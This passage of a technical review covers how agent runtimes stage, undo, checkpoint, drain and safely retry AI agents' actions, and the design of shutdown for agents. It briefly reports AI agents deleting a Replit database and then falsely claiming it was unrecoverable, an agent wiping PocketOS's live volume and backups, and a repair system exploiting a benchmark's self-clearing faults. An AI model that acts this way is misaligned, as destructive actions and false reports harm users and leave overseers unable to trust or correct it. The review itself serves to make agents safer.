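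In a further combined test, four agents worked on two shop orders. Each agent read an order, paused to plan, changed the order and sent a confirmation that couldn't be recalled. At a 30 percent fault rate, 65 percent of runs ended cleanly with Atomix, 25 percent with checkpoint replay and 24 percent with a saga. Locking the entire workflow gave 62 percent, and Atomix fell to 25 percent without its check for outdated reads. Most of Atomix's lead over checkpoint replay and the saga therefore probably exists because it stops agents overwriting each other's work.

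Mohammadi and colleagues wrote all the competing mechanisms themselves, as simplified versions inside one test program. They say these aren't full copies of any production system. Their own prototype runs in a single process, and they haven't shown that it would work across several machines.

### Checking the task as a whole

Holding effects back only helps if something decides correctly when to release them. Atomix leaves that decision to the operator. It allowed all 22 attempts to commit a result that made no sense for the task when it had no extra check, and none when it had one.

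*Cordon* (2026) concentrates on this check. In its example, an agent investigating a computer outage reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for the engineers' chat channel. Reading logs and notifying the team are both normal, but together they could publish the key. A rule applied to one call at a time may miss this, especially if the summary has changed the wording.

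Cordon therefore holds the task's effects back while the task runs. Changes to local files go into a shadow state, a separate view of the workspace where the agent can read its own changes and continue working while the real files stay the same. Messages and other outside actions go into an effect outbox. Cordon also records which results the agent used to produce later ones, so it can trace the chat message back to the log with the key. At the end, it checks all this against the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the operator's policy. If the task passes, Cordon updates the real files and releases the outside actions. Otherwise, it discards the pending changes and actions.

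Before committing, Cordon writes a list of everything it is about to change or send. After a crash, it uses its records to decide what to do. It can abort a task that had not started executing. If a task stopped partway through a command, Cordon sends it to a person for review because it can't tell how far the command got. Actions still waiting in the outbox stay there. Cordon resends an action only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete and that a repeat would be safe.

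In tests on 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped the harmful effect in advance every time. In one workflow, a cleanup command stayed inside the folder where the agent had permission to work, but deleted a large number of files. The plain agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45. Adapters that imitated existing defences, such as output filters and rules for individual tools, stopped 14 in advance, missed 26 and noticed 5 only afterward.

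These figures need some caution because the team built both the workflows and the adapters, and the workflows target the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for. A system that blocked every task would also have scored 45. Tests on ordinary tasks partly address that concern, because Cordon doesn't seem to interfere with routine work. On a subset of τ-bench, the agent scored 90.0 percent with Cordon and 87.5 percent without it. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line, it scored 100 percent both times.

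Holding effects back slowed the 45 workflows moderately, from an average of 25.6 seconds with the plain agent to 31.4 seconds when every risky action was approved in the test. A person would presumably need longer than the extra six seconds to read the plan. When the risky actions were rejected, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because some tasks ended early. Discarding the shadow state took a median of about 4 milliseconds.

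*Cordon* acknowledges that its guarantees apply only to effects the runtime can see. They don't cover changes a plugin makes through its own hidden connection. Likewise, a tool call that bypasses Atomix's adapters isn't covered.

### When the agent needs a real reply

Holding back an action also delays its reply. This hardly matters for a confirmation email at the end of a trip, but an agent often can't continue without the reply. If the runtime applied Cordon's rule to the trip and held every outside action, the flight booking would stay in the outbox too. The agent would lose the benefits of booking early and would have no booking reference to put in the email.

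Some tasks would get stuck. Suppose the flight arrives at midnight, and the agent emails the hotel to ask whether reception will be open. It needs the answer before it can book the room, but the runtime won't send the email until the task is complete, so the agent can't finish.

Atomix avoids part of this problem by letting reversible actions go ahead and return real replies. For the question to the hotel, the operator would have to split the task so that the agent sends the email in one transaction and books the trip in another. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend transactions of roughly this size, each covering a phase of the agent's work instead of a whole long workflow. But each commit makes some effects final, so if someone stops the task during its third phase, the emails from the first two have already been sent. Staging therefore protects less of a task when the agent more often needs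 replies to irreversible actions.

The substitute reply can also cause problems. If the agent mistypes the client's address, an ordinary email tool may return an error that the agent can correct. With a gate, the agent sees only "queued", and the error appears when the runtime releases the email, after the agent may have finished. A model might also wrongly tell the client that it has sent an email when the email is still queued. Once the release is over, the runtime itself should report the real outcome to the user.

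For these reasons, it makes sense to hold back only the effects that nobody can undo, and to use the provider's own hold for scarce things such as seats and rooms. Where a provider offers no hold, booking immediately and cancelling later if necessary is often the best option, even if cancelling incurs a fee.

### Grading effects before the call

This division depends on developers labelling each tool correctly. If they mark the email tool as reversible, Atomix sends the email immediately and later looks for a way to compensate. This happened in the 300 leaks out of 500. In a different test, mislabelling a tool let out 17 irreversible effects in 200 trials, and omitting a compensation let out 35.

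An operator who is unsure which resources a tool touches should choose the broader label. A label that covers too much makes agents wait for each other unnecessarily but causes no damage. Atomix misses conflicts when the label is too narrow, and these missed conflicts broke the rules of the test task in 66 of 200 trials. Treating an unknown tool as irreversible also does little harm here, because a gate usually only delays the call.

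Two labels can also be too crude. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) grades each call on five levels before it runs. The top level is for tools that another tool exactly reverses. The second is for actions that are reversible under a stated condition, and the third is for actions that can be compensated for at a loss. The bottom two levels both score zero and cover actions that use something up permanently and actions whose effects leave the system, such as sending emails.

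A person writes these grades by hand for each tool, along with a weight $w$ for how confident they are. An action that can be compensated for at a loss scores

$$\phi = w(1 - w_{\text{loss}}),$$

where $w_{\text{loss}}$ stands for the size of the loss. If we take this as the share of the price that the client can't recover, the $50 fee on a $300 hotel gives a loss of about 0.17. With full confidence, the booking scores 0.83 and passes the threshold of 0.80. With a confidence of 0.95, it scores 0.79, and POLAR refuses it. For a sequence of actions, the lowest score counts, so a single email brings the total to zero.

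Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six fairly small models on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. They attempted 150 runs for each model in each of three areas. On airline tasks, four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all three areas, only 8 of the 18 pairings of model and area improved, and retail scores often fell sharply. For example, gpt-oss-120B's retail score fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

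The blocked calls suggest why. POLAR blocked 150 attempts by gpt-oss-120B to return delivered items and 103 attempts to exchange them. A customer who asks to return a pair of shoes wants the return to go through, even if the shop can't easily reverse it. The version of POLAR in the main tests checked whether an action was reversible, but not whether the customer had authorised it.

It is also unclear how much the grading contributed. When Kang and colleagues removed all but the top level on airline tasks, POLAR blocked almost every change, because no airline tool exactly reverses another. The tested model's measured gain was 0.087, compared with 0.080 under the usual levels. The results came from separate runs and could easily differ by chance, but they provide no evidence that careful grading did better than blocking nearly every change. The benchmark also scores completed tasks and doesn't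 measure prevented harm.

Grades like these seem more useful for deciding how to handle a call than whether to allow it. For the trip, a runtime could book the flight and hotel immediately and put the email behind a gate, whereas a strict veto would block the email and the client would never get her confirmation. Labelling mistakes would still matter. Kang and colleagues note that if someone forgets to mark an irreversible effect, POLAR may approve the call because of another, more favourable label.

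### Releasing more than one irreversible effect

Even with perfect labels, a gate can't guarantee that several irreversible effects will either all happen or all fail. Suppose the agent is also buying the client a nonrefundable $80 museum ticket. Atomix holds back both the purchase and the email until the task commits, then releases them one after the other. If the purchase succeeds and the mail server then fails permanently, the client has a ticket she may not know about. Mohammadi and colleagues call this a partial commit. Without a shared commit protocol, Atomix can only retry a limited number of times, then stop and record which effects succeeded and which failed.

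Releasing the effects in the right order can limit the damage, as ordering the steps does in a saga. The museum ticket purchase should go first because tickets may have sold out while the agent was booking the hotel, and the email should go last because it describes the other steps.

A stop between buying the ticket and sending the email presents the same choice as a failure at that point. The runtime can no longer take back the ticket, and withholding the email would only keep the client from learning about it. But if the client has called off the trip, the queued email is wrong, and a short message about the ticket would be more useful. To send that message, the runtime needs a record of the purchase that survives the stop.

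## Restoring a saved state

Restoring a checkpoint doesn't require a compensating action for each tool, as a saga does, or a label for each effect, as staging does. If a coding agent has run 200 commands in a project folder, a developer can restore the copy saved before the first command without working out what any of them did. This is especially useful when effects are hard to predict, as with an installation script that changes dozens of files. It is also the natural way to undo a deletion, because no later action can recreate a deleted file unless someone kept its contents.

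Within the deployer's own systems, restoring a checkpoint also works when the outcome of a call is unknown. The runtime has to ask the rental company about the car, but if the interrupted call had been a write to a local database, restoring the earlier state would give the same result whether or not the write had succeeded. The operator only has to make sure that the interrupted program has ended before the restore, since a later write would change the data again.

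### Snapshots and logs

The simplest checkpoint is a full copy, but copying a large disk takes a long time. Many storage systems therefore use snapshots, which preserve the state of a disk at one moment. A snapshot is quick to take because at first it shares all its data with the live disk. When a program later changes something, the system keeps the old version for the snapshot. If the snapshot shares data with the live disk, losing the disk also destroys the snapshot.

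Databases also keep logs. With a write-ahead log, the database writes a description of each change to disk before it changes the data. After a crash, it uses the log to reapply committed changes that had not yet reached the data files. An undo log stores the old value of whatever a transaction changes, so the database can restore it if the transaction fails. Databases normally discard undo entries once no transaction needs them, so an engineer can't count on them to reverse what an agent did last week.

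Point-in-time recovery combines a backup with an archive of the write-ahead log. Suppose a company backs up its database at midnight, and an agent deletes a table at 14:32. An engineer can restore the midnight copy and have the database replay the logged changes up to 14:31. This works even if nobody saved a checkpoint just before the deletion, but the engineer needs to know when the damage began. If the agent had been entering wrong prices since 09:00, restoring the database to its 14:31 state would also restore most of the wrong prices.

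### What a restore erases

Restoring a whole database has the same fault as resetting the airline's seat count, but it affects every record changed since the chosen moment. Suppose the company that runs the trip-booking agent keeps all its clients' trips in one database. The agent starts at 10:00 and saves the flight reference at 10:04 and the hotel reference at 10:07. At 10:08, an employee corrects another client's passport number. Somebody stops the agent at 10:10, and an engineer restores the database to 10:00, which erases the passport correction along with the two references.

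The other client's passport number is wrong again. The restore has also deleted both booking references, although the airline and the hotel still have the bookings. The company would have been better off leaving the database alone and using the references to cancel the bookings.

An engineer can avoid some of this by restoring the old state into a separate copy and moving only the damaged records back into the live database. This works well if the agent deleted a table that nobody has touched since. It is harder if employees have built on the agent's changes, because the engineer has to decide which later work still makes sense. Korth and colleagues studied a similar problem with dependent transactions. The company can also give the agent its own copy of the data, so that a restore affects nobody else, but someone then has to merge the results. In either case, the company should store the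 record of what the agent has booked or sent somewhere the restore doesn't touch.

### GoEX and limits on damage

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal for building undo into an agent's runtime. It argues that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to check the proposed code beforehand. Reviewing an action after it runs is acceptable only if people can reverse a bad result or have limited the harm in advance, so GoEX combines undo with "damage confinement".

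For files, GoEX can use Git, a program that keeps past versions of a folder's contents. It confines the agent to that folder because Git doesn't track changes elsewhere. For databases, the user chooses between two methods. The first holds the transaction open until the user accepts or rejects the result. The database can then guarantee the rollback, but other users may have to wait. The second avoids the wait by committing the change at once and relying on the language model to write an operation that reverses it, which may be wrong. GoEX first tests the reversal on a small mock database, which the model also writes. This could catch an obvious mistake, but the mock database may lack the unusual records that would make the reversal fail on the real one.

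Saving state after every action takes memory and computing time. Patil and colleagues suggest grouping actions and saving only between groups, so the user can go back to the start of a group but not to a point inside it.

Saving a copy first can sometimes make an action reversible even when the outside service offers no rollback. For instance, a runtime can save an email on the user's machine before deleting it from their mailbox. A copy can't undo sending an email, so GoEX uses damage confinement instead. A user might let the agent read emails but not send them. The paper gives the example of someone who would accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but wouldn't let the agent deal with their bank.

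The prototype releases the credentials for a service if the user's request contains that service's name. This is crude, since a request to leave Slack alone would also release the Slack credentials. The paper presents a design and a list of open questions but doesn't measure how often the undo works.

### An undo stack for cloud repairs

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, did measure what undo contributes. STRATUS is a group of agents that repairs failures in cloud services. One agent carries out repairs and another undoes them. Before each attempt, the system records the current state, $s_{\text{pre}}$. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands, which lead to a new state, $s_{\text{post}}$. STRATUS scores the severity of a state $s$ as

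$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of active alerts, $|V|$ the number of broken service commitments and $|L|$ the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive, and a system that is completely down has infinite severity. The attempt commits only if the system is still up and

$$\mu(s_{\text{post}}) \leq \mu(s_{\text{pre}}).$$

Otherwise, the undo agent restores $s_{\text{pre}}$. The paper calls this rule transactional no-regression. Under it, no completed attempt can leave the system with a higher severity than when the failure was first detected, because a committed attempt can't raise the score and an aborted one restores the starting state. The proof assumes that the undo is exact and that only one agent makes changes at a time.

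STRATUS keeps a stack of the repair agent's actions, along with the earlier states of the components they changed. The undo agent works back through the stack from the newest entry. It restores only those components, so it erases less of other people's work than a full restore would. Kubernetes, the platform used in these tests, continually adjusts the running system to match a written description, so restoring the old description is often enough to undo a change.

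STRATUS rejects an action that has no undo, or replaces it with one that does. For example, if the agent tries to delete a file, the runtime moves the file to a backup volume instead.

The team compared the full system with two reduced versions on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark that simulates failures in cloud services. All three used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Version | Problems solved, out of 13 | Average time | Average cost |
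|---|---|---|---|
| Undo, then retry | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Retry without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

Retrying from the state left by a failed repair solved only one more problem than not retrying, and it took longer than the full system. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the difference between nine and three is large enough to suggest that undo helped. A stronger model might benefit less from undo, because more of its first attempts would succeed.

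The results on a second benchmark, ITBench, are less convincing. STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems (50 percent), compared with 9.2 percent for the benchmark's own agent. But in eight problems, it exploited the fact that the simulated fault disappeared when the failing component restarted. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work on real faults, such as a wrong setting that persists after a restart.

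The severity rule also covers only what the score measures. If an agent removed customer records without triggering an alert, the score wouldn't change and the attempt could commit. STRATUS relies on its separate filter to block such an action, but the paper acknowledges that the filter's rules may miss some destructive commands. It also says that exact undo is difficult for application-specific data and interactions with outside systems. Kang and colleagues object that STRATUS builds the recovery path as it goes, so people can inspect it only after the actions have run.

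The guarantee has a more serious gap for someone who wants to stop the agent, because the proof considers only the states between attempts. One of the paper's example repairs shuts down every running copy of a service, installs a patch and starts three new copies. The severity rises from 15 to 22 during the repair and ends at 11. If someone killed all the agents after the first command, the service would stay down unless the stack had survived and another program could run the undo. Customers would notice the outage, since the middle state is hidden only from the other agents.

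How well this works outside tests is unclear. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, lists rollback of agents' actions among several practices whose evidence comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

### Two deletions and their backups

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, which runs an online service for building software, deleted a database and said that restoring it was impossible, but checkpoints later restored it. A language model can make a confident claim about recovery without having checked which copies exist. Someone who believed the claim might spend days re-entering data by hand, so it is worth checking the platform's own list of checkpoints first.

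A backup can't protect data from a deletion that also removes the backup. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the storage volume behind the live service of a company called PocketOS, including the backups the company kept on that volume. Accounts differ on how much data PocketOS eventually recovered.

In both cases, the operator could have copied what the agent damaged in advance, so neither deletion had to be permanent. Replit's checkpoints survived the deletion, but the backups on PocketOS's volume did not. A company can reduce this risk by keeping at least one copy in a separate account that the agent's credentials can't reach. It can also delay when deletions take effect. Turning deletions into moves, as STRATUS does, would also help, but only if the agent had no other way to delete the storage.

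### When the agent forgets what it has done

A checkpoint covers only systems that the deployer can snapshot. The company that runs the trip-booking agent can restore its own database, but not the airline's or the hotel's. It can also restore the agent's memory, but this can make matters worse if the bookings remain.

*AgentGit* (Li, Ping and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that saves and restores this kind of memory by adding checkpoints to LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Each checkpoint contains the conversation history, tool call records, environment variables and intermediate reasoning. A developer can return to any checkpoint and start a new branch without losing the old one.

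The main benefit is that the agent doesn't have to repeat work when a developer wants to compare several ways of doing a task. If a task has $n$ steps and step $i$ has $x_i$ options, trying every combination from the beginning takes

$$n\prod_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

steps. With checkpoints, it takes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{j=1}^{i} x_j.$$

For a task with one way to do the first step and two ways to do each of the next three, this reduces 32 steps to 15. Li and colleagues tested AgentGit on a four-step task of finding and analysing abstracts of scientific papers. It finished faster than LangGraph alone and two other frameworks, while using about as much text as LangGraph alone. Nothing in this task needed undoing, since searching for a paper twice does no harm. The project page, *Agent Git* (2025), advertises that the software can reverse database writes and calls to other services, but the experiment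 didn't test this.

Restoring the agent's memory from midway through booking the trip would be riskier. Suppose the runtime saved a checkpoint after the flight was confirmed, the agent then booked the hotel, and someone stopped it. If the runtime restores that checkpoint and continues, the agent won't remember the hotel and may book a second room for $300. Cancelling one of the rooms would cost $50. In tests by Mohammadi and colleagues, checkpoint replay sent repeat messages for the same reason.

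A restore can also bring back old permissions. If the runtime had saved the checkpoint before the client withdrew her approval to use her card, the restored memory would still include that approval. *Always-On Agents* reports that in checkpoint systems for agents, a simple restore can duplicate an earlier effect or revive an authority that was meant to lapse. The remedy it describes is to record irreversible effects and use that record to decide how the agent should resume.

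The same survey counts 27 works out of 435 with a rollback mechanism, but this number combines three different abilities. Some systems revert the agent's stored facts, some compensate for a half-finished task, and some undo an outside effect such as a payment. According to the survey, the last kind is the rarest. None of the 435 works reports how often recovery succeeds after corruption or what resources it requires. The low count is probably not due to a lack of searching, because many of the survey's searches targeted rollback and related topics, although the survey doesn't claim to be complete.

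When a runtime restores an agent's memory, it should leave the record of outside actions as it was when the agent stopped, and add that record to the restored memory before the agent continues. An append-only log, to which programs can add entries but not change old ones, works well for this. *Always-On Agents* describes a 2026 runtime by Nakajima that computes all of an agent's state from such a log. This allows exact replay, but the log keeps growing.

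With this record, the agent could tell that it had already booked the hotel. For the car, the log would contain a request but no reply, so the agent could not tell from any checkpoint whether the client has a car. The reply might have arrived if the runtime had waited a few more seconds before ending the process.

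## Letting running work reach a safe point before termination

If an operator kills the trip-booking agent during the car request, the request has already gone out, so the kill only prevents the runtime from receiving the answer. An operator who waits a few seconds first loses very little and may learn whether the client has a car.

When a runtime drains, it accepts no new work and lets running work finish or reach a safe point before shutting down. For an agent, a safe point is a moment when no call with side effects is in flight and the log contains the result of every earlier one. Stopping then leaves no unknown outcomes, which is the main reason for draining.

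Draining can also leave less to repair. Programmers write compensating actions for completed steps, so a confirmed car booking is easy to cancel. If work stops after the rental company's server has reserved the car but before it has charged for it, a person may have to sort it out. If the car was the last uncertain step, the runtime may be able to finish booking the client's trip.

The argument is weaker for commands on the operator's own machines. If the agent has started a script that deletes files one by one, killing the script after two seconds saves the files it hasn't reached. The runtime must therefore distinguish calls where stopping early would prevent some of their effects from calls where it wouldn't. It doesn't have to wait for calls that only read data, or for the model's next reply, because neither has external effects.

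### How Kubernetes stops a program

Server engineers face this problem whenever they replace a program that is serving customers. Kubernetes, the platform in the cloud-repair tests, runs programs in units called pods. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, deleting a pod starts a grace period, which lasts 30 seconds unless the operator has set another value. The shutdown has four parts:

1. Kubernetes marks the pod as terminating, and load balancers, which distribute incoming requests, stop sending it regular traffic. This happens alongside the next steps, so a late request may still arrive.
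2. If the operator has defined a pre-stop hook, which is a command or request that prepares the program for shutdown, Kubernetes runs it.
3. Once the hook has finished, Kubernetes sends the main process a termination signal called TERM. The program can catch this signal, finish its open requests and exit.
4. If any process is still running when the grace period ends, Kubernetes sends KILL, which a program can't catch.

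The hook and the program's shutdown share one grace period. Kubernetes' *Container Lifecycle Hooks* gives the example of a 60-second grace period, a hook that takes 55 seconds and a program that then needs 10 seconds to stop. Kubernetes kills that program five seconds into its shutdown. If the hook is still running when the grace period ends, Kubernetes extends the period once, by two seconds.

This sequence suits a web server because its work comes from customers, so cutting off traffic stops new work. An agent's next tool call comes from its own loop, which the load balancer doesn't control. The main process also keeps running during the pre-stop hook and receives TERM only afterward. Suppose the operator's hook spends 15 seconds copying log files, and the rental company replies after 12. The agent could email the client her confirmation a second later, even though someone has already ordered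 the shutdown. The hook should therefore start by signaling the runtime to drain.

In rare cases, Kubernetes runs a hook twice, so a hook that cancels bookings must be safe to repeat. If the Kubernetes program on the machine restarts during the grace period, the full period begins again, so the wait can last longer than 30 seconds.

Kubernetes also supports sidecars, which are helper programs that it stops only after the main ones have ended. The program that writes the agent's log would work well as a sidecar, since it could record results until the agent has finished. But if the agent uses up the whole grace period, Kubernetes immediately ends everything still running.

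An operator can skip the wait by forcing the deletion. Kubernetes then removes the pod from its records without confirming that the program has ended, and a new pod can take the same name. A replacement agent could then start work on the trip while the old one is still waiting for the car.

### Cancelling and terminating in Temporal

Temporal's software divides a task into a workflow, which is the code that determines the steps, and activities, which are steps such as a call to an airline. Temporal's *Cancellation and termination* describes two ways to stop a workflow. Cancellation sends the workflow a request, and its code can then undo completed steps and notify other systems before the workflow closes. Termination closes the workflow immediately, before its code can respond, so a saga's compensations don't run.

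Temporal's *Cancellation*, a guide for Python programmers, compares cancelling a workflow to sending a process the TERM signal, and terminating a workflow to killing the process. It recommends termination only for a workflow that is stuck and doesn't respond to cancellation. Temporal records who requested either kind of stop and why, which helps anyone who later has to decide whether to finish the work or undo it.

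Neither method necessarily stops an activity that has already begun. A cancellation reaches a regular activity only when the activity sends a heartbeat, a periodic signal that it is still working. An activity that never sends one runs to completion. After a termination, according to an answer in the forum thread *What exactly happens when we do terminate and cancel a workflow?*, Temporal's server doesn't notify the programs carrying out the activities, so they keep running them. Steps the workflow hasn't reached won't start. If someone terminated the trip workflow during the car request, the client would get no email but might still get a car, and the closed workflow couldn't cancel it.

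Operators have to allow time for a cancellation to finish. Another forum thread, *When a Workflow is cancelled, how is the ongoing execution handled?*, explains that the cancellation request returns "OK" as soon as the service accepts it, possibly long before the clean-up is done. A script that shut down the machines on receiving this "OK" would interrupt the clean-up. Programmers can set a workflow to wait until a running activity has completed or reported that it was cancelled.

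Temporal doesn't forcibly stop a cancelled workflow, so faulty clean-up code could keep one open indefinitely. An operator can add a deadline, like the grace period in Kubernetes, by cancelling the workflow, waiting for a set time and terminating it if it is still open.

### The process plant

Industrial process plants are an older example of systems that must be shut down in sequence. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) contrasts them with escalators, which anyone can stop by pressing a red button. Stopping an escalator is generally safe, although an unwarranted stop can injure riders.

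In a chemical plant, stopping everything at once can cause an accident. Suppose a reactor mixes two liquids that give off heat as they react. If an operator cuts all the power, the feed pumps stop, but so do the stirrer and the cooling pump, and the liquid already in the vessel keeps heating up. It is safer to stop the feed first, keep cooling and stirring until the reaction has died down, and then switch off the rest.

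When an agent is being shut down, new tool calls should stop first. The runtime should stop last, because it has to deal with work that has already started.

*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers the shutdown of agents under test, gives a software example of the same danger. An agent sends a regular signal, and another task starts if the signal stops. Stopping the agent would trigger that task, so whoever stops the agent has to disable the task first. If a service must keep running, a trusted replacement has to take over before the agent stops.

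The comparison with a plant is limited because engineers can work out a plant's safe states in advance, while an agent's safe point depends on what it is doing. Perez notes that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but that such requirements rarely specify what counts as one. Perez also warns that a capable AI system might work around its operators, which a reactor can't do. This raises the separate question of whether a suspect agent should get a grace period at all.

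### A drain procedure for agents

For an agent, a drain can follow these steps:

1. Admit no new task or tool call. The runtime refuses any further calls from the model and sends it no more prompts. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, notes that checking for a stop only once per step can let a call slip through, so it is safer to check before every tool call and every request to the model. The runtime also withdraws open approval requests. Otherwise, somebody could press "Allow" on an old screen and start a step after the stop.

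2. Freeze queued and scheduled calls. These include retries, timed jobs, unsent messages and work passed to other agents. The runtime shouldn't delete them yet, because it may need them to finish the task. It should also disable anything that the stop itself would trigger. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) warns that stored tasks, triggers and credentials derived from the original ones can remain active after the process that created them has ended.

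3. Wait for calls in flight until a deadline. The deadline must fall before the end of the grace period to leave time for the remaining steps. If ending a local command early would prevent damage, the runtime ends it and waits until it has actually exited.

4. Record each call as done, not done or unknown. A call counts as done or not done only if the runtime has evidence, such as a reply from the rental company. If the deadline passes without any, the outcome is unknown. This only works if the runtime has logged each call before starting it.

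5. Decide for each task whether to finish or compensate. This depends on why someone stopped the agent and whether the task has passed its pivot. Carrying out the decision may take longer than the grace period, so the runtime writes it to the log, where another program can find it and continue.

6. Hand the residue to a named person. The handover should list booking references, fees, unknown outcomes and any cancellation deadlines. If it goes to a shared inbox, everyone may assume that someone else is dealing with it while the free cancellation period runs out.

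7. End the process, then check that nothing it started is still running. In 15 of 88 runs of Joshi's harness, processes that tools had started were still alive one second after the harness exited. *Safe AI Evaluation* also recommends checking for pending tasks and remaining access.

The right length for the wait in step 3 depends on how long calls usually take. Suppose a call lasts $d$ seconds, the stop comes at a random moment during it, and the runtime can wait $w$ seconds. The chance that the outcome remains unknown is

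$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{w}{d}\right).$$

For a 20-second call, waiting 5 seconds leaves the outcome unknown 75 percent of the time. Waiting 20 seconds always gives an answer unless the reply is lost, so it is worth waiting up to the length of the slowest ordinary call. If a command takes an hour, the runtime will usually have to end it or leave another program to watch it.

### A reply after 12 seconds

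Suppose the rental company's confirmation arrives 12 seconds after someone presses stop. With a 30-second grace period, the runtime waits up to 20 seconds for calls in flight and reserves 10 for the remaining steps, so it receives the confirmation. With a 5-second grace period, it waits 4 seconds and reserves one, so it stops waiting before the confirmation arrives.

| Time after the stop | 30-second grace period | 5-second grace period |
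|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The runtime refuses new calls and freezes the email | The runtime refuses new calls and freezes the email |
| 4 seconds | Still waiting for the car | The runtime records the car as unknown and alerts a person |
| 5 seconds | Still waiting for the car | The process ends |
| 12 seconds | The runtime records the car as booked and saves the reference | The rental company confirms the booking, but the process is gone |

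If an engineer only wants to restart the server, the longer grace period lets the runtime send the email and finish booking the trip for $820 before it exits. With the shorter grace period, the next process has to check with the rental company whether the car was already booked before it continues, or it may book a second car.

If the client has called off the trip, the runtime with the longer grace period can identify at second 12 the three bookings it has to cancel. Suppose each cancellation also takes 12 seconds. Cancelling them one after another would take 36 seconds, but only 18 seconds of the grace period remain. The cancellations can run in parallel, so all three could finish by second 24. The client would pay the hotel's $50 fee and anything the rental company charges for cancelling.

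If the runtime can't finish a cancellation in time, it should leave the cancellation to another program. A cancellation that started 28 seconds into the shutdown would probably still be running when Kubernetes killed the process, which would leave another operation whose outcome is unknown.

The 5-second drain is still better than a sudden kill, because the runtime can save any other results that arrive in the first four seconds, and the person it alerts may be able to cancel the car while cancellation is still free.

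### A stop that didn't stop the command

A drain works only if the runtime can detect when a call has actually ended. Joshi built a desktop harness called Crewroom and tested it against a checklist. In its one-shot mode, which handles a single request and then exits, Joshi used a tool to run a 30-second command and pressed Ctrl-C after 4 seconds.

In all three trials, the harness immediately reported the command as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and completed its side effect. The harness exited after about 30 seconds with the code that normally indicates success.

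A timeout caused a similar error. In the one run that tested it, the harness reported that a command had timed out after 3 seconds, but the command kept running and completed its side effect. A hard kill led to a more accurate record. When Joshi killed the harness 4 seconds into a 30-second command, the command also stopped in all three trials. After the restart, the harness reported the outcome to the model as unknown.

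This is weak evidence of how common the problem is. The test used Joshi's own private program and scripted replies instead of a real model, and nobody else checked the scoring. But developers have little reason to exaggerate faults in their own products. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) also found that effects could still occur after agent frameworks had reported a cancellation or timeout.

Falsely recording that a request was stopped can cause more trouble than recording its outcome as unknown. Suppose the runtime had recorded the car request as aborted, but the rental company booked the car anyway. If the client had called off the trip, the recovery program would cancel the flight and hotel, find no car to cancel and report that everything was settled. The client would discover the mistake when she saw the $120 charge. If she still wanted the trip, the program would book a second car. If the log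 had listed the outcome as unknown, the program would have checked with the rental company first.

On the operator's own machines, a false record can also make recovery start too soon. Suppose the agent is copying 1,000 files into a shared folder when someone stops it. The runtime records the copy command as aborted while it is still running, so the recovery program deletes the 400 copies it finds. The command then adds the other 600.

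To avoid this, the runtime should log the request to stop and the end of the work as separate events, and record the end only when it has evidence, such as the command's exit. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* applies a similar rule to the shutdown of an entire agent system, with three possible results. "Quiescent" means that the stopped work can no longer commit anything under its old authority, "not quiescent" means that some work is still open, and "indeterminate" means that there isn't enough evidence to tell. Neither of the last two results can change to "quiescent" just because a cancellation succeeded or time passed.

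Under this rule, some outcomes may stay unknown for a long time, or permanently if an outside service never responds. If the rental company offers no way to look up the booking, the runtime may have to resend the car request, which is safe only if the company can recognise it as a repeat.

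## Making retries and reversals safe to repeat

Recovery often means sending the same request twice. A saga retries a cancellation that got no answer, an outbox relay resends its last message after a crash, and an agent restored from a checkpoint may repeat whatever it did after the checkpoint. If the repeated request takes effect again, the recovery causes new damage.

### What a timeout leaves open

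A timeout shows only that no reply arrived in time. Suppose the network loses 1 percent of requests to the rental company and 1 percent of its replies. Out of 10,000 booking calls, 100 never reach the company, and another 99 lose their reply after the company has booked the car. The runtime gets no answer in any of these 199 cases, but the car is booked in about half of them. *Advanced error handling*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, points out that restoring the connection doesn't show whether the original request succeeded.

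Without other information, a runtime can either never retry a call, so that the call happens at most once, or retry until it gets a reply, so that the call happens at least once. According to *Execution Guarantees of Activities*, a thread on Temporal's forum, Temporal runs each activity at least once, or at most once if the developer disables retries. Disabling retries makes sense for a bank transfer through a system that can't recognise repeats, because a person can then find out what happened before anyone sends more money.

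Systems described as "exactly once" usually combine at-least-once delivery with a receiver that recognises duplicates, so a request that arrives three times takes effect only once. The receiver also has to return the original result each time, because the sender is still waiting for it.

Even a request that has the same effect whether it runs once or twice in a row can be unsafe to retry if someone else changes the same data in between, as Lee, Park and colleagues (2015) show in *Implementing Linearizability at Large Scale and Low Latency*. Suppose an agent sets a client's hotel arrival time to 18:00, but the reply to the agent gets lost. If the client then moves her arrival to 22:00, the agent's retry moves it back to 18:00. To prevent this, the hotel's system must recognise the retry as an old request.

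### Keys and stored results

An idempotency key is a label that identifies one intended operation. The sender attaches the same key to every attempt, and the procedure has four steps:

1. The runtime creates the key and writes it to disk, along with the exact request.
2. It sends the request with the key.
3. The provider checks the key. If the key is new, the provider carries out the request and stores the result. Otherwise, it returns the stored result.
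4. The runtime writes the result to disk. If no reply arrives, it resends the same request with the same key or asks the provider what happened.

The first log entry has to be written before the call, so that an interrupted call still leaves a trace. This can leave an entry for a request that was never sent, but that does little harm because a retry or a query will resolve it.

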